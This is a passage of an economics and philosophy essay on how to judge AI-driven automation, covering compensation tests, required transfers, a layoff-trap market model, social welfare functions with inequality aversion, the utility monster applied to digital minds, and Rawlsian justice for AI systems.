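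Defenders of the test reply that losses even out over time. Econlib (2009) reports an argument from a debate that if a society adopts every policy whose benefits exceed its costs, everyone will gain more than they lose over the years, and even someone who is unlucky could have expected to gain. The post objects that this cannot be true of literally everyone, because more than six billion people have very different preferences. That is right, but a defender could claim only that nearly everyone gains, which would not weaken the argument much.

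How far the weaker claim holds depends on the size and number of the changes. Suppose a person faces 100 unrelated changes, each equally likely to raise her yearly income by $300 or lower it by $200. On average she ends up $5,000 ahead, and her chance of ending up behind is about 2 percent. If she instead faces a single change that is equally likely to raise her yearly income by $30,000 or lower it by $20,000, the average gain is the same, but her chance of losing is 50 percent, and there may be no later change to make up for a loss.

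The extreme scenario is much more like the single large change. It would lower income from work for roughly 55% of the labour force within a few years, and many of them would be too old to start again. The losses are also connected, since an accountant, her husband in sales and her daughter looking for a first office job could all lose at once. If robots later took over physical work, some people who had retrained as electricians would lose a second time. The reply therefore works badly for a change of this size, although it works well for a long series of small improvements in trade or technology.

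### Nine percent of GDP

The extreme scenario passes the test easily. Because the model has one final good, the compensating variations sum to the increase in total income, so the test gives the same result as the output standard. That increase is 32.9 points on the index where no-AI income is 100. Compensating cognitive occupations for their 11.6-point loss would take about 9 percent of the larger GDP, a transfer that Korinek and colleagues compare in size to Social Security and Medicare combined.

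They write that the rest of the economy would remain more than 20 percent ahead after such a transfer, but the lead calculated from the index numbers is about 53 percent. Other workers and owners of capital together receive 62.6 points without AI and 107.1 with it, so giving up 11.6 to compensate the cognitive workers would leave them with 95.5. The GDP gain is already net of the cognitive workers' loss, so subtracting that loss from it would count the loss twice.

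Subtracting the extra depreciation brings the economy's gain down to about 23 points. That is still twice the cognitive workers' loss of pay.

### Tabarrok's calculation

In September 2026, the economist Alex Tabarrok reached a more optimistic conclusion in *How Much Redistribution Will AI Require?*, published on Marginal Revolution. He asked how large a transfer would keep workers' total income at what it would have been without AI. His method can be written as one formula.

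Without AI, workers receive the old labour share multiplied by no-AI GDP. With AI, they receive the new labour share multiplied by AI GDP. The required transfer is the first amount minus the second. Dividing by AI GDP expresses it as a share of the economy that would have to pay it:

transfer ÷ AI GDP = old labour share × (no-AI GDP ÷ AI GDP) − new labour share

If the result is negative, workers as a whole already gain and need no transfer. The first term on the right is the break-even labour share, the lowest share at which workers lose nothing in total. Tabarrok assumes that without AI the economy would grow by 2 percent a year and workers would receive 60 percent of income. He then looks ten years ahead under three views of AI.

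| View | Yearly growth with AI | Break-even labour share | New labour share | Transfer, share of GDP |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pessimist, after Daron Acemoglu | 2.1% | 59.4% | 56.6% | 2.7% |
| Optimist, close to Tabarrok's own view | 4.1% | 48.9% | 51.4% | 0% |
| Techno-optimist, after Dario Amodei | 10% | 28.2% | 22.9% | 5.3% |

The rounded inputs give 2.8 percent in the first row, where Tabarrok reports 2.7. He finds the last row the most surprising. In it, AI displaces three-quarters of labour income and workers end up with less than a quarter of GDP, yet about a twentieth of GDP would fully compensate them as a group, because the economy has become so large. He correctly concludes that one cannot tell much from the labour share alone about how much redistribution a country would need.

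For the extreme scenario, the same formula gives a strangely small transfer of about 0.1 percent of GDP. GDP is 1.324 times its no-AI level and the labour share falls from 60 to 45.2 percent, so the transfer is 0.60 ÷ 1.324 − 0.452. Korinek and colleagues get 9 percent for the same economy in the same year.

The two figures differ because Tabarrok's formula treats all workers as if they were one person. In it, the electrician's raise cancels the accountant's pay cut, even though the electrician doesn't send the accountant any money. Tabarrok acknowledges that workers in particular occupations could still lose a lot even if total labour income is maintained, but his formula cannot measure those losses.

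Tabarrok's proposal for repayment has the same weakness. He suggests cutting federal payroll taxes, which raise about 6 percent of GDP, and replacing them with a broad consumption tax that owners of capital would also pay. In the extreme scenario, much of that tax cut would go to electricians and builders, who would already have gained a great deal. People without jobs pay no payroll tax and would gain nothing from the cut, so he adds that they might need some transfers.

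Dividing people into smaller groups can only raise the required repayment or leave it unchanged, because gains within each group offset fewer of the losses. The 9 percent figure must be corrected before this rule applies, because it covers a set of jobs rather than a set of people. When an accountant becomes an electrician, her old salary counts as a loss to cognitive occupations even if she now earns more. Counting only the cognitive workers who keep their jobs at lower pay and those who become unemployed lowers the person-by-person repayment within the model to between 6 and 7 percent of GDP, still far above Tabarrok's zero.

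Compensating the losers would probably take more in a real economy than in the model, because cognitive workers would not all fare alike. For example, if two workers each earn 100 without AI and both fall to 88.5 with it, repaying them takes 23. If one instead rises to 120 and the other falls to 57, their average pay still falls by 11.5 percent, but repaying the loser takes 43. Income from shares and pensions would reduce the amount needed, since it would already make up part of some workers' losses.

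How the economist groups people doesn't affect whether the economy passes the test, because the total stays the same. It does affect how much money the winners would have to transfer to compensate the losers, and the economy can pass the test without any of that money being transferred.

### When repayment takes most of the gain

Korinek and colleagues also describe a less favourable scenario. AI spreads and raises productivity only as much as in their substantial scenario, but it automates as heavily as in the extreme one, and displaced workers have just as much trouble finding other jobs. AI also creates no new tasks for people, and capital responds weakly to higher returns. GDP ends 7.2 percent above the no-AI path, while total labour income falls by 4.3 percent of no-AI GDP. Keeping cognitive workers at their no-AI income would take a transfer equal to 84 percent of the GDP gain.

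This can happen with what the economists Daron Acemoglu and Pascual Restrepo call "so-so technologies", which are not much more productive than the workers they replace.

Repaying the losers here would take about 6 points on the scale where no-AI income is 100. The winners receive about 13 points, so they could repay the 6 and still have 7 left. Those 7 points are the whole GDP gain, not just 16 percent of it, because the GDP gain is again already net of the loss. Counted in income alone, an economy like this passes the test whenever GDP rises at all.

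The margin is much smaller than in the extreme scenario, though, and other costs could use it up. Replacing equipment in the larger capital stock would take roughly 2 of the 7 points. The remaining 5 would disappear if workers needed about 80 cents on top of every dollar of lost pay to be as well off as before, for instance because they valued the work itself. In the extreme scenario, the margin would disappear only if they needed about $2 on top of every dollar.

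Hicks pointed out that almost any way of compensating the losers, such as rearranging taxes, will itself affect production, and that an economist should count this effect before approving a reform. He expected many reforms with small gains to fail this test. An AI boom that raised GDP by 7 percent and took nearly as much from cognitive workers could well be one of them.

### A market in which both sides lose

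A change passes the compensation test if the winners gain enough to be able to repay the losers. *The AI Layoff Trap* (Hemenway Falk and Tsoukalas, 2026) describes a market in which competition can destroy much of what the winners would have gained.

Several identical firms sell the same product, and each decides what share of its tasks to give to AI. AI costs less per task than a worker, but each additional task is harder to automate. Workers spend part of their income on the firms' products. Those who lose their jobs recover only part of their pay, so every layoff reduces total spending on those products. The price falls until the firms have sold everything they make, so they all share the lost revenue equally.

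In one of the paper's illustrations, a task costs $1.00 in wages or 30 cents with AI, so automating it saves 70 cents. Laid-off workers recover 30 percent of their pay, and workers spend half their income in this market, so each automated task costs the market 35 cents in sales. With seven firms, the one that automates loses only 5 cents of this, and its rivals lose the other 30. The cost of handing over one more task rises steadily from nothing for the first task to $1.00 for the last. Each firm therefore automates 65 percent of its tasks, the point where that cost equals the 70 cents saved minus the firm's own 5 cents in lost sales. If the firms could decide together, they would count the full 35 cents in lost sales and stop at 35 percent.

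| Average per task | No automation | Firms decide together | Firms compete |
|---|---|---|---|
| Share automated | 0% | 35% | 65% |
| Change in profit | 0 | +6.1 cents | +1.6 cents |
| Workers' income | $1.00 | 75.5 cents | 54.5 cents |

Owners and workers are both worse off when the firms compete than when they decide together. Every firm can foresee this, but none can prevent it by laying off fewer workers, since it would give up some of its own savings and still suffer from its rivals' layoffs. More competition makes the problem worse, because each firm then bears a smaller share of the lost sales that its layoffs cause.

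The paper's main result uses coordinated automation as its baseline, not an economy without AI. In this example the owners still do slightly better than they would with no automation. They do worse when AI saves less than the market loses in sales. Suppose AI costs 70 cents a task, workers spend 80 percent of their income in the market, and switching tasks to AI is free. Automating a task saves 30 cents and eliminates 56 cents of sales, but the firm that automates loses only 8 cents of those sales. All seven firms therefore automate everything, and profits fall by 26 cents per task. Neither the workers nor the owners in this market have gained anything they could use to compensate the other.

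Hemenway Falk and Tsoukalas find that a tax on profits would not change how much firms automate, because it takes the same fraction of whatever they earn, so the most profitable choice stays the same. A government could use such a tax to repay workers, but the waste would continue. A tax on each automated task, equal to the loss that automating it causes rivals, would remove the waste. In the first example, that tax is 30 cents.

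The result rests on strong assumptions. The basic model has one market, one period and fixed wages, and owners spend none of their profits on the product. Hemenway Falk and Tsoukalas relax several of these assumptions and find that the problem usually shrinks without disappearing. If owners spent half their profits in the market, for example, the firms in the first illustration would still automate about 61 percent of their tasks. They argue that with many markets the losses would be larger, because laid-off workers would buy less of everything. But whatever owners spend or invest in other markets supports sales and jobs there, which a model of one market leaves out.

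The model also measures profits and wages in dollars. In its basic version, firms produce the same quantity of goods however much they automate, so revenue falls only because prices fall, which benefits customers who still have their incomes. Hemenway Falk and Tsoukalas concede that their measure understates the real gains in consumption from more productive AI. The model therefore gives a good reason to expect too much automation in markets with many competing firms, but a much weaker reason to expect AI to make a whole country poorer.

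They add that layoffs have not yet happened on the necessary scale, and that the sign to look for would be profits falling during mass layoffs. The extreme scenario leaves out this feedback from lost wages to lost sales. If the feedback proved strong, the estimated gain of 32.6 points for owners would be too high, and they would have less with which to compensate cognitive workers.

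## Weighting gains by who receives them

The compensation test gives every dollar the same weight, whoever gains or loses it. A social welfare function, a formula that combines everyone's income or welfare into one number, makes the choice of weights explicit. Economists can use it to rank any two economies, even when some people gain and others lose.

### From incomes to a ranking

The simplest version takes three steps. An economist lists each person's yearly income. She converts each income into a number for welfare, using a curve that flattens as income rises, because an extra $1,000 does more for a cleaner than for a millionaire. Then she adds up the numbers. The usual curve is

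u(c) = c^(1−η) ÷ (1−η)

where c is a person's income and η (the Greek letter eta) is inequality aversion. At η = 1 the formula would divide by zero, so economists use the logarithm, log c, instead. At η = 0 the curve is a straight line, and the sum is simply total income.

If one person has half the income of another, an extra dollar counts 2^η times as much when the poorer person receives it, which is twice as much at η = 1 and four times as much at η = 2. At η = 2 the formula becomes −1/c, which is always negative but rises toward zero as income grows.

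A sum of logarithms is hard to interpret, so in 1970 the British economist Anthony Atkinson proposed translating it back into money. His equally distributed equivalent income is the amount that, if everyone received it, would produce the same total welfare as the actual incomes. Suppose one person has $20,000 and another $80,000, so the average is $50,000. At η = 1 the equivalent income is $40,000, and at η = 2 it is $32,000. Atkinson measured inequality by the gap between the average and the equivalent income as a share of the average, which is 20 percent at η = 1. Someone with that degree of inequality aversion would accept losing up to a fifth of all income if the two people then shared the rest equally.

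### Two reasons for favouring the poor

Utilitarians count a unit of welfare equally whoever receives it, so they favour the poor only because money does more for them. Prioritarians also favour the poor because they think the same gain in welfare matters more the worse off its recipient is.

The difference between utilitarianism and prioritarianism is clearest when no money is involved. Suppose a doctor has one pill that would raise either of two patients' welfare by 10 units. One patient is at 20 and the other is at 80. A utilitarian doctor would be indifferent. A prioritarian doctor who takes the square root of each patient's welfare before adding would score the first patient's gain at 1.0 and the second's at 0.54, so she would give the pill to the worse-off patient.

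Utilitarians and prioritarians can recommend opposite transfers. In the 1970s Sen considered a disabled person who gets less welfare from any given income than a healthy person does. A utilitarian would give the disabled person less money, because money does more for the healthy person. A prioritarian may give the disabled person more, depending on how much extra weight she puts on the worse off.

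Income data alone cannot separate the two reasons. If welfare is the square root of income, a utilitarian is using η = 0.5. A prioritarian who takes the square root again is using η = 0.75, but so is a utilitarian who thinks extra money loses its value a little faster. The last two would rank every distribution of income the same way.

### Harsanyi's argument for adding

Utilitarians long took it for granted that welfare should be summed. The economist Harsanyi (1955), in *Cardinal Welfare, Individualistic Ethics, and Interpersonal Comparisons of Utility*, gave them an argument. Greaves, in *A reconsideration of the Harsanyi-Sen-Weymark debate on utilitarianism*, sets out its three conditions:

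1. The ranking of risky prospects by how good they are overall obeys expected utility theory, the standard theory of rational choice under risk. This theory gives each outcome a number, called its utility, and ranks prospects by their probability-weighted average.
2. The ranking of prospects by how good they are for each individual obeys the same theory.
3. If one prospect is at least as good as another for everyone, it is at least as good overall, and if it is also better for someone, it is better overall. *Harsanyi Utilitarian Theorems without Tears* calls this principle Ex-Ante Pareto, because it compares people's prospects before anyone knows how things will turn out.

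Harsanyi proved that the overall ranking must then follow a sum of individual utilities, provided that each person's scale is chosen suitably.

An example with two people shows why. A miserable life scores 0, an excellent life scores 100, and a life scores 50 if it is exactly as good for a person as a coin toss between those two. Policy S gives Ann and Bea a life of 50 each. Under policy T, a coin toss decides who gets 100 and who gets 0. The two policies are equally good for Ann and equally good for Bea, so by the third condition they are equally good overall. T has only two possible outcomes, and an impartial judge would consider them equally good, so each must be as good as T and therefore as good as S. A society with lives of 100 and 0 is therefore no worse than one with two lives of 50.

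Prioritarians usually reject the third condition. Suppose S gives each woman only 49. T is now the better prospect for both, but it is certain to leave one of them miserable. A prioritarian who adds square roots scores S at 7 + 7 = 14 and T at 10 + 0 = 10, however the coin lands. She argues that if we know what pattern of lives will result, we should judge that pattern. Harsanyi's defenders can reply that she is overriding the choice both women would make, and that before the toss she cannot name anyone she is protecting. This is a serious objection to prioritarianism, but it applies only when a change improves everyone's prospects. AI may not be such a change, since an accountant already knows that she is more exposed to it than an electrician is.

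Sen and the economist John Weymark objected on different grounds. Harsanyi's utilities describe how people should rank gambles, and Sen and Weymark saw no reason to think that these utilities also measure amounts of welfare. If it is reasonable to be cautious about gambling with one's welfare, a sum of these utilities isn't a sum of welfare. Greaves replies that before decision theory, words like "well-being" did not refer to one exact scale, so Harsanyi was free to supply one. She calls the dispute "a semantic storm in a teacup". If she is right, the distinction between the utilitarian and prioritarian reasons is also less sharp than it looks, because it depends on which scale of welfare we choose.

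Harsanyi had a second argument, which imagines an observer who is equally likely to turn out to be any member of society. He thought that a rational observer in this position would choose the society with the highest average utility. (John Rawls later started from a similar idea and reached a very different rule.)

### The 2030 economy as a hundred people

A social welfare function is calculated from each person's income, but the index numbers for the extreme scenario give only totals for three kinds of income. Suppose 100 people share the 100 points of income on the no-AI path: 10 owners who live only on capital income, 50 cognitive workers and 40 other workers. These headcounts are illustrative and do not come from Korinek and colleagues.

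| Group | Income each, no AI | Income each, with AI | Change in sum of log c | Change in sum of −1/c |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 owners | 4.00 | 7.26 | +5.96 | +1.12 |
| 50 cognitive workers | 0.75 | 0.52 | −18.56 | −30.05 |
| 40 other workers | 0.57 | 0.86 | +16.92 | +24.42 |
| All 100 | 1.00 (average) | 1.33 (average) | +4.32 | −4.51 |

Total income rises by a third. The sum of logs rises by about 4.3, so AI is an improvement at η = 1. At η = 2 the corresponding sum falls by about 4.5, so AI makes things worse. The result changes at an η of about 1.4. Harsanyi's observer, who might turn out to be any of the hundred people, would choose the economy with AI if her attitude to risk matched η = 1, but the one without AI if it matched η = 2.

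Atkinson's measure puts the size of these changes into money. The table below adds the milder substantial scenario, using the same headcounts.

| Equally distributed equivalent income | No AI | Substantial | Extreme |
|---|---|---|---|
| η = 0 (average income) | 1.00 | 1.08 | 1.33 |
| η = 1 | 0.79 | 0.82 | 0.83 |
| η = 2 | 0.71 | 0.74 | 0.69 |

At η = 1, the extreme scenario is equivalent to a 4.4 percent raise for everyone and the substantial scenario to a 3.7 percent raise, so nearly all of the extreme scenario's advantage in total output disappears. At η = 2, the substantial scenario is the best of the three economies, and the extreme scenario is worse than having no AI.

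Whether the sum of logs rises or falls at η = 1 depends on how many workers are in each group. It rises if there are fewer than about 55 cognitive workers and falls if there are more. With 58 cognitive workers and 32 others, it falls by about 2. The model's equal starting wages would mean about 56 cognitive workers and 34 others, and the sum would then fall by about half a point. The division into 50 and 40 instead means that cognitive workers start out paid a third more than the others, which is probably closer to reality and makes their losses count for less.

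Ownership matters even more. Suppose the ninety workers in the original division together own a fifth of the capital, in equal shares. The sum of logs then rises by about 13, and the sum at η = 2 rises by about 9 instead of falling. Spreading a modest share of the capital would therefore make the extreme scenario an improvement at both values of η.

The table also treats all 50 cognitive workers as if they earned the same, so it doesn't show the unemployed separately. Anthropic reports that reviewers of the draft criticized the model itself on similar grounds, because it doesn't follow individual workers and so gives only a coarse picture of how displacement harms them. In the scenario, about 39 of the 50 would stay in cognitive jobs, about 6 would move into other occupations and about 5 would be out of work. If the owners paid each unemployed person 0.2, a fifth of the old average income,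 the sum of logs would rise by 5.8 and the sum at η = 2 would fall by 6.5. If they paid only 0.1, the gain would shrink to 2.4 and the loss would grow to about 31.

If even one unemployed person had no income at all, both sums would be infinitely negative, and no gain to anyone else could make up for it. This is unlikely in practice, since people without earnings usually live on savings, family or benefits. But it shows that at high values of η the verdict depends largely on the incomes of a few people at the bottom, which the scenario does not project.

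### How economists choose η

One way to estimate η is to observe how people deal with risk. Someone whose income is equally likely to be $50,000 or $150,000 might instead accept a certain income below the $100,000 average. If the lowest certain income she would accept is about $86,600, her choices fit η = 1, and if it is $75,000, η = 2. Estimates vary widely. Raj Chetty (2006) derived a value of about 1 from how people adjust their working hours when pay changes. Rajnish Mehra and Edward Prescott (1985) found that even a value of 10 could not explain why American shares had paid so much more than safe bonds.

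Economists also estimate η from income tax rates, by assuming that the government meant the tax to reduce every taxpayer's welfare by the same amount. Then η equals log(1 − marginal tax rate) ÷ log(1 − average tax rate). For someone who pays 30 percent of her income in tax and 40 percent on the last dollar, this gives 1.43. David Evans (2005) applied the method to 20 rich countries and found values of about 1.4. The assumption is doubtful, because tax rates also reflect lobbying, elections and fear of driving people away.

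Surveys can measure the curve more directly. Richard Layard, Guy Mayraz and Stephen Nickell (2008) used answers about happiness and life satisfaction from more than 50 countries to estimate how quickly the benefit of extra income declines. Their estimate of 1.26 assumes that a step from 6 to 7 on the scale means as much as a step from 3 to 4. Other researchers ask people how much waste they would tolerate in a transfer from rich to poor. Moritz Drupp and colleagues (2018) surveyed about 200 experts on long-term public projects, whose recommended values ranged from 0 to 5, with a median of 1.

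Happiness surveys capture only the utilitarian reason for favouring the poor, while questions about transfers can also capture a belief that the poor should have priority. A prioritarian should therefore use a higher value than a happiness estimate such as 1.26.

Most values of η that economists use lie between 1 and 2. The switching point in the example with 50 cognitive workers is 1.4, so the extreme scenario is a slight improvement at Layard's estimate and slightly harmful at 1.5. Better estimates of η would probably not settle whether the scenario is an improvement, because uncertainty about who owns the capital matters at least as much.

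### Weights in government

Government analysts usually add up what people would pay for a policy, which favours those who can pay more. Manski (2025), in *What is the general Welfare?*, discusses a review of criminal justice research in which following this method would move police officers from a poor neighbourhood to a wealthy one. The review admits that such results are troubling but defends the method by appealing to the compensation test. It also recommends studying equity separately, but Manski objects that it never explains how to combine the two analyses into a decision.

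Distributional weights are one way to combine the size of gains and their distribution in a single measure. In November 2023 the US Office of Management and Budget revised Circular A-4, its guide to analysing federal regulations, to allow agencies to weight benefits and costs by income. The revised circular recommended a value of 1.4 for η, which measures how quickly the value of an extra dollar falls as income rises. At that value, a dollar counts as about $2.64 for someone with half the median income and about 38 cents for someone with twice the median. Agencies that used the weights also had to publish the unweighted result. In January 2025 President Trump ordered the office to revoke the new circular and restore the 2003 version, which asks agencies to describe distributional effects separately.

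The British government has used such weights for longer. The 2022 edition of the Green Book, the Treasury's guide to appraising public spending, uses an η of 1.3, so a pound for someone on half the median income counts as much as about £2.46 for someone on the median income. The Treasury warns that the weights are uncertain and expects analysts to show results with and without them.

Critics such as the economist Arnold Harberger (1978) objected that weights can justify very wasteful projects. At η = 1.4, a project could take $1 from someone with twice the median income, deliver 15 cents to someone with half the median, and still pass. A tax and a cash benefit would help the poorer person at much lower cost. This is a good argument against using building projects or safety rules to redistribute income when the government is willing to use taxes instead. It is much weaker when nobody plans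 a transfer, because the choice is between the project and nothing.

Another limitation of these weights is that they are fixed for each income group, which works only if the policy changes incomes a little. In the hundred-person example, with η = 1.4 and a weight of 1 for someone on the average income, weights based on incomes before AI give the extreme scenario a weighted gain of about 14 points. Weights based on incomes afterwards give a loss of about 13, and the full formula gives a gain close to zero. Cognitive workers start out better paid than other workers and end up worse paid, so whether their dollars get extra weight depends on which set of incomes the analyst uses. For a change of this size, an agency would have to apply the full formula to everyone's income before and after.

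### Whose values the formula should express

In *The Political Economy of AI*, Kasy (2024) argues that we should judge AI with social welfare functions. An AI system maximises one measurable objective, such as clicks or profit, in a society whose members want different things, so it nearly always creates winners and losers. Someone has to decide how to compare their gains and losses, and Kasy wants this decision made openly. For small changes, he multiplies each person's gain or loss by a weight and adds up the results.

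A social welfare function measures how everyone's lives are affected, which leads to different conclusions from the fairness tests that computer scientists often apply. One such test requires that the people an algorithm selects from each group perform equally well on average. A firm that could predict perfectly who would be productive could pass this test by hiring only those people, however poor the rejected applicants became. Kasy considers this close to a libertarian standard, because it depends on whether the firm pursued its own goal without bias.

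Kasy also infers the weights from a government's choices to see whose interests it serves. If it rejects a transfer that would cost capital owners $1 and give unemployed people 90 cents, it values a dollar for the unemployed at no more than $1.11 for the owners. He thinks the owners of data and computing power now choose what AI maximises, and the people affected should control this democratically. Justifying that conclusion requires a theory of politics as well as a welfare function. A well-meaning company could use the same welfare function, though Kasy doubts that firms will give up much profit to do so.

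Manski is concerned about where the weights come from. He notes that in the standard theory of income taxation, researchers have chosen the degree of inequality aversion themselves instead of measuring how much equality people want. He warns that economists may pick a welfare function that supports the policy they already favour. He would instead build it from people's actual preferences, including those about how others fare. Experiments have found that many people care about inequality or equal opportunity, while the usual formulas assume that everyone cares only about their own consumption and leisure.

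Such preferences could change the verdict on AI. At η = 1, the extreme scenario is worth a 4.4 percent raise for each of the hundred people. If they would each give up more than about 4 percent of their income to avoid living in such an unequal economy, that gain would disappear. Researchers could ask people about this using hypothetical choices, as health economists already do to measure how people value different states of health. Britain's health service relies on the average answers when deciding which treatments to fund.

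Manski acknowledges that some people want more inequality or favour discrimination against certain groups, and his approach would have to count those preferences too. He quotes the economist Marc Fleurbaey, who explains that analysts usually leave out altruism and jealousy so that nobody's share depends on how much goodwill or malice others feel. This is a strong reason for caution, because call-centre workers' losses should not count for less if most people dislike them. A government could use surveys to learn how much inequality aversion people support in general, without letting them decide whose gains and losses count for more.

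### The utility monster

Kasy notes that we have to decide whose welfare counts before calculating anything. He mentions foreigners, future generations and animals. AI systems may eventually belong on this list, and they would pose an unusual problem for any formula that adds up welfare.

In 1974, the philosopher Robert Nozick imagined a "utility monster", a creature that gets so much more welfare from resources than people do that utilitarians would have to give it everything. He thought this refuted utilitarianism. Hong (2024), in *Group prioritarianism*, points out that digital minds might one day come close to being utility monsters, because they could be cheap to run and might experience hundreds of years of life in a short time. Nobody knows whether AI systems can have welfare, but Hong considers what would follow if they could.

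Suppose the resources needed for one happy human could support ten AI systems, each with a hundred times the human's welfare. Replacing one human with ten such systems raises both total and average welfare. If each replacement is an improvement, the best outcome is to replace every human.

Giving priority to the worse off does not prevent AI systems from outweighing humans. If a human has 1 unit of welfare and ten AI systems have 100 each, a prioritarian who takes square roots counts the human's life as 1 and each AI system as 10, so the ten systems add up to 100. Even if welfare above the best human level counted for nothing, ten lives at that level would outweigh one. Diminishing returns reduce the value of giving more to one individual, but resources can also go to creating new individuals.

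Some theories avoid the conclusion by holding that an outcome can be better only if it is better for some particular person. Creating an AI system does not make that system better off than it would have been, because it would not otherwise have existed. But under this view, most populations with different members cannot be compared. Hong finds that every other welfarist theory he considers either recommends replacement or gives no reason against it.

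Hong's own theory, group prioritarianism, adds up the welfare within each group, applies diminishing returns to each group's total, and then sums the results. In his example, AI systems produce 1,000 times as much welfare per unit of resources as humans. If the diminishing returns follow a square root curve, the best division gives each group resources in proportion to its efficiency, so humanity gets about 0.1 percent. If they follow a logarithmic curve, efficiency doesn't affect the division and each group gets half. Humanity survives in both cases, but its share differs by a factor of 500, and Hong does not say which curve is right.

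The theory also depends on what counts as a group. It becomes ordinary utilitarianism if everyone belongs to one group and ordinary prioritarianism if each person is a separate group, and both of those views recommend replacement. Hong suggests that the relevant groups are those that help explain large differences in welfare, but he admits that he has no full theory of which groups count. He relies partly on judgements about which distributions are better, so someone who doubts that humanity deserves a separate share has little reason to accept his grouping.

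Another difficulty is that splitting a group can raise the total. Two groups with 500 units each score higher than one group with 1,000, so a government might seem to improve the world by slightly oppressing some people and so making them a separate group. To block this, Hong holds that populations made up of different groups cannot be compared. He accepts the awkward consequence that creating a group through oppression does not make the world worse either.

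A group's total welfare can also be high even when each member is poor. Hong imagines a few rich royals and an enormous population whose lives are barely worth living. The poor group may have the larger total because it has so many members. His theory could then rank adding one more royal, with a merely acceptable life, above doubling the welfare of everyone in the poor group. He considers other ways to measure a group's welfare that might avoid this result, but they have their own problems, and he is willing to accept some counterintuitive conclusions for the sake of human survival.

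## What justice requires for the worst-off

In *A Theory of Justice* (1971), the philosopher John Rawls asked which principles people would choose for their society if they knew nothing about their own place in it. Behind this "veil of ignorance", they wouldn't know whether they would be rich or poor, what talents they would have, or what they would want from life. Rawls thought that whatever principles they chose would be fair, because they couldn't tailor them to suit themselves.

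John Rawls argued that a person who didn't know her own place in society would choose two principles of justice. The first gives everyone the same basic liberties, such as freedom of conscience and the right to vote. The second allows social and economic inequalities only if everyone has a fair chance at the better positions and the inequalities most benefit the least advantaged. The last condition is called the difference principle. Basic liberties and fair opportunity take priority over it, so a society may not give up either to make the poor richer.

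Rawls measured advantage by what he called primary goods, which people need whatever their aims in life. They include income and wealth, positions of authority and responsibility, and the social conditions for self-respect. If income is the only thing that differs, the principle is easy to apply. Suppose a country can choose among three tax systems:

| Tax system | Income, worse-off half | Income, better-off half | Average |
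|---|---|---|---|
| Full equality | $20,000 | $20,000 | $20,000 |
| A | $40,000 | $60,000 | $50,000 |
| B | $35,000 | $85,000 | $60,000 |

Full equality leaves everyone poor because nobody earns more by training for difficult work. The difference principle ranks A highest because the worse-off half has the most there. It ranks B lower, even though B would give the better-off half $25,000 more than A and the worse-off half only $5,000 less.

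### Harsanyi's objection

Harsanyi's impartial observer, who is equally likely to be anyone, would instead choose the option with the highest average utility. In the example, she would choose B unless her inequality aversion were above about 2.5, which is higher than most economists assume.

In a 1975 reply to Rawls, Harsanyi imagined someone in New York with a dull, badly paid job who is offered a much better one in Chicago. She would have to fly there, and the plane might crash. Someone who judges every option by its worst outcome would stay in New York.

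Rawls answered that the choice behind the veil is unlike ordinary risks because the chooser has no basis for assigning probabilities, is deciding about her entire life, and would be left by some societies in a position she could not bear. But a society can rule out such positions by guaranteeing a minimum income, and can then maximise the average. Otsuka (2025), in *Reciprocity, Justifiability to Each, and the Difference Principle*, argues that a chooser behind the veil would prefer this combination to the difference principle. If $35,000 is enough for a decent life, she would choose B.

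Late in his life, Rawls relied more on the idea of reciprocity. He argued that everyone gains by moving from full equality to system A, but a further move to system B would benefit the better-off at the expense of the worse-off. Otsuka objects that this depends on the order in which we compare the systems. Everyone also gains by moving from full equality to B, so someone who considered B first could complain that a further move to A benefits the worse-off at the expense of the better-off.

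Otsuka still thinks the difference principle has a sound defence that doesn't rely on the veil. He uses the philosopher Thomas Nagel's example of a family with one healthy and one disabled child. If the family moves to the city, the healthy child's welfare will be 20 and the disabled child's 10. If it moves to a suburb, they will be 25 and 6. The suburb has the higher total, but Otsuka would choose the city, because the suburb makes the worse-off child worse off for the sake of one who is already better off.

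Suppose instead that the family has only one child, who is equally likely to turn out healthy or disabled. Otsuka would then choose the suburb, since it gives that child the better prospects. The veil makes the first case equivalent to the second, as if the two children were two possible futures of one person. Otsuka thinks this ignores the disabled child's complaint. In his view, the best argument for the difference principle is that the better-off could not justify any other principle to the worst-off. This will not persuade someone who accepts Harsanyi's argument for adding up welfare, but the defence no longer depends on a chooser who refuses to take any risk.

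### From institutions to AI systems

Rawls applied his principles to the "basic structure" of society, meaning its main institutions and how they work together. These include the constitution, property law, the organisation of the economy and the family. He did not ask whether each invention or business decision helps the poor. If companies in two countries replace their call-centre staff with the same software, the former staff may be left destitute in one country but have a decent income and a good chance of finding other work in the other. Under the difference principle, the first country's institutions are at fault, whatever the principle implies about the company.

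In *Toward a Theory of Justice for Artificial Intelligence* (2022), DeepMind researcher Gabriel argues that some AI systems have become part of what Rawls called the basic structure of society. Examples include systems that help decide who gets parole, welfare payments, public housing or a loan. In Gabriel's view, these systems meet two conditions that Rawls gave for applying principles of justice. They deeply affect people's life prospects, and they influence whether inequalities grow until some people have to accept whatever terms the rich offer.

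For such systems, Gabriel derives several requirements from Rawls. The people who deploy a system must be able to justify it publicly, which means testing it beforehand and explaining in plain language how well it performs. An organisation's private goals are not sufficient justification. The system must respect basic liberties, which Gabriel thinks may now have to include a right to privacy. It should also help people of similar ability have similar chances, which may require correcting for existing social disadvantages.

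The difference principle adds the most demanding requirement. Gabriel holds that an AI system fails if it makes the most disadvantaged worse off in absolute terms, whatever its other benefits. The system should also do as much for them as any alternative design could. Suppose a welfare agency can choose between two systems for checking claims. The first saves $10 million a year but wrongly rejects 2,000 people. The second saves $4 million and wrongly rejects 200. Judged on savings alone, the first is better. Gabriel's standard favours the second, unless the agency would use the additional $6 million to help the poorest claimants more than the extra wrongful rejections hurt them.

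He doesn't think a society can let companies build whatever they like and then make up for it by redistributing income. Some inequalities are easier to prevent than to repair, particularly when they affect self-respect. A benefit cheque replaces lost pay, but it may not restore someone's social standing.

Judging systems individually, though, would mean rejecting a design that is slightly worse for poor people but might produce enough tax revenue to make them better off overall. Gabriel's requirement is most convincing for systems that decide directly what poor people receive, such as the one that checks welfare claims. It is harder to apply to software that changes wages throughout the economy, because the software's effect on the worst-off depends on taxes, benefits and training that its designers don't control.

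### Who is worst off in 2030

In the extreme scenario, the people who lose are often not the poorest. Under its percentages for workers who keep their jobs, an accountant's pay would fall from $90,000 to about $80,000, while a cleaner's would rise from $30,000 to about $40,000. The accountant loses as much as the cleaner gains, but she still earns twice as much, so the difference principle gives her no claim to compensation. A policy of repaying every loser would send her $10,000 a year, and if the money came from general taxes, the cleaner would pay part of it.

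The model groups the accountant with a call-centre agent who earned $32,000 and can't find another job. Rawls suggested that the least advantaged could be everyone who earns no more than an unskilled worker, or everyone with less than half the median income. By either definition, the agent would probably be among the least advantaged and the accountant would not.

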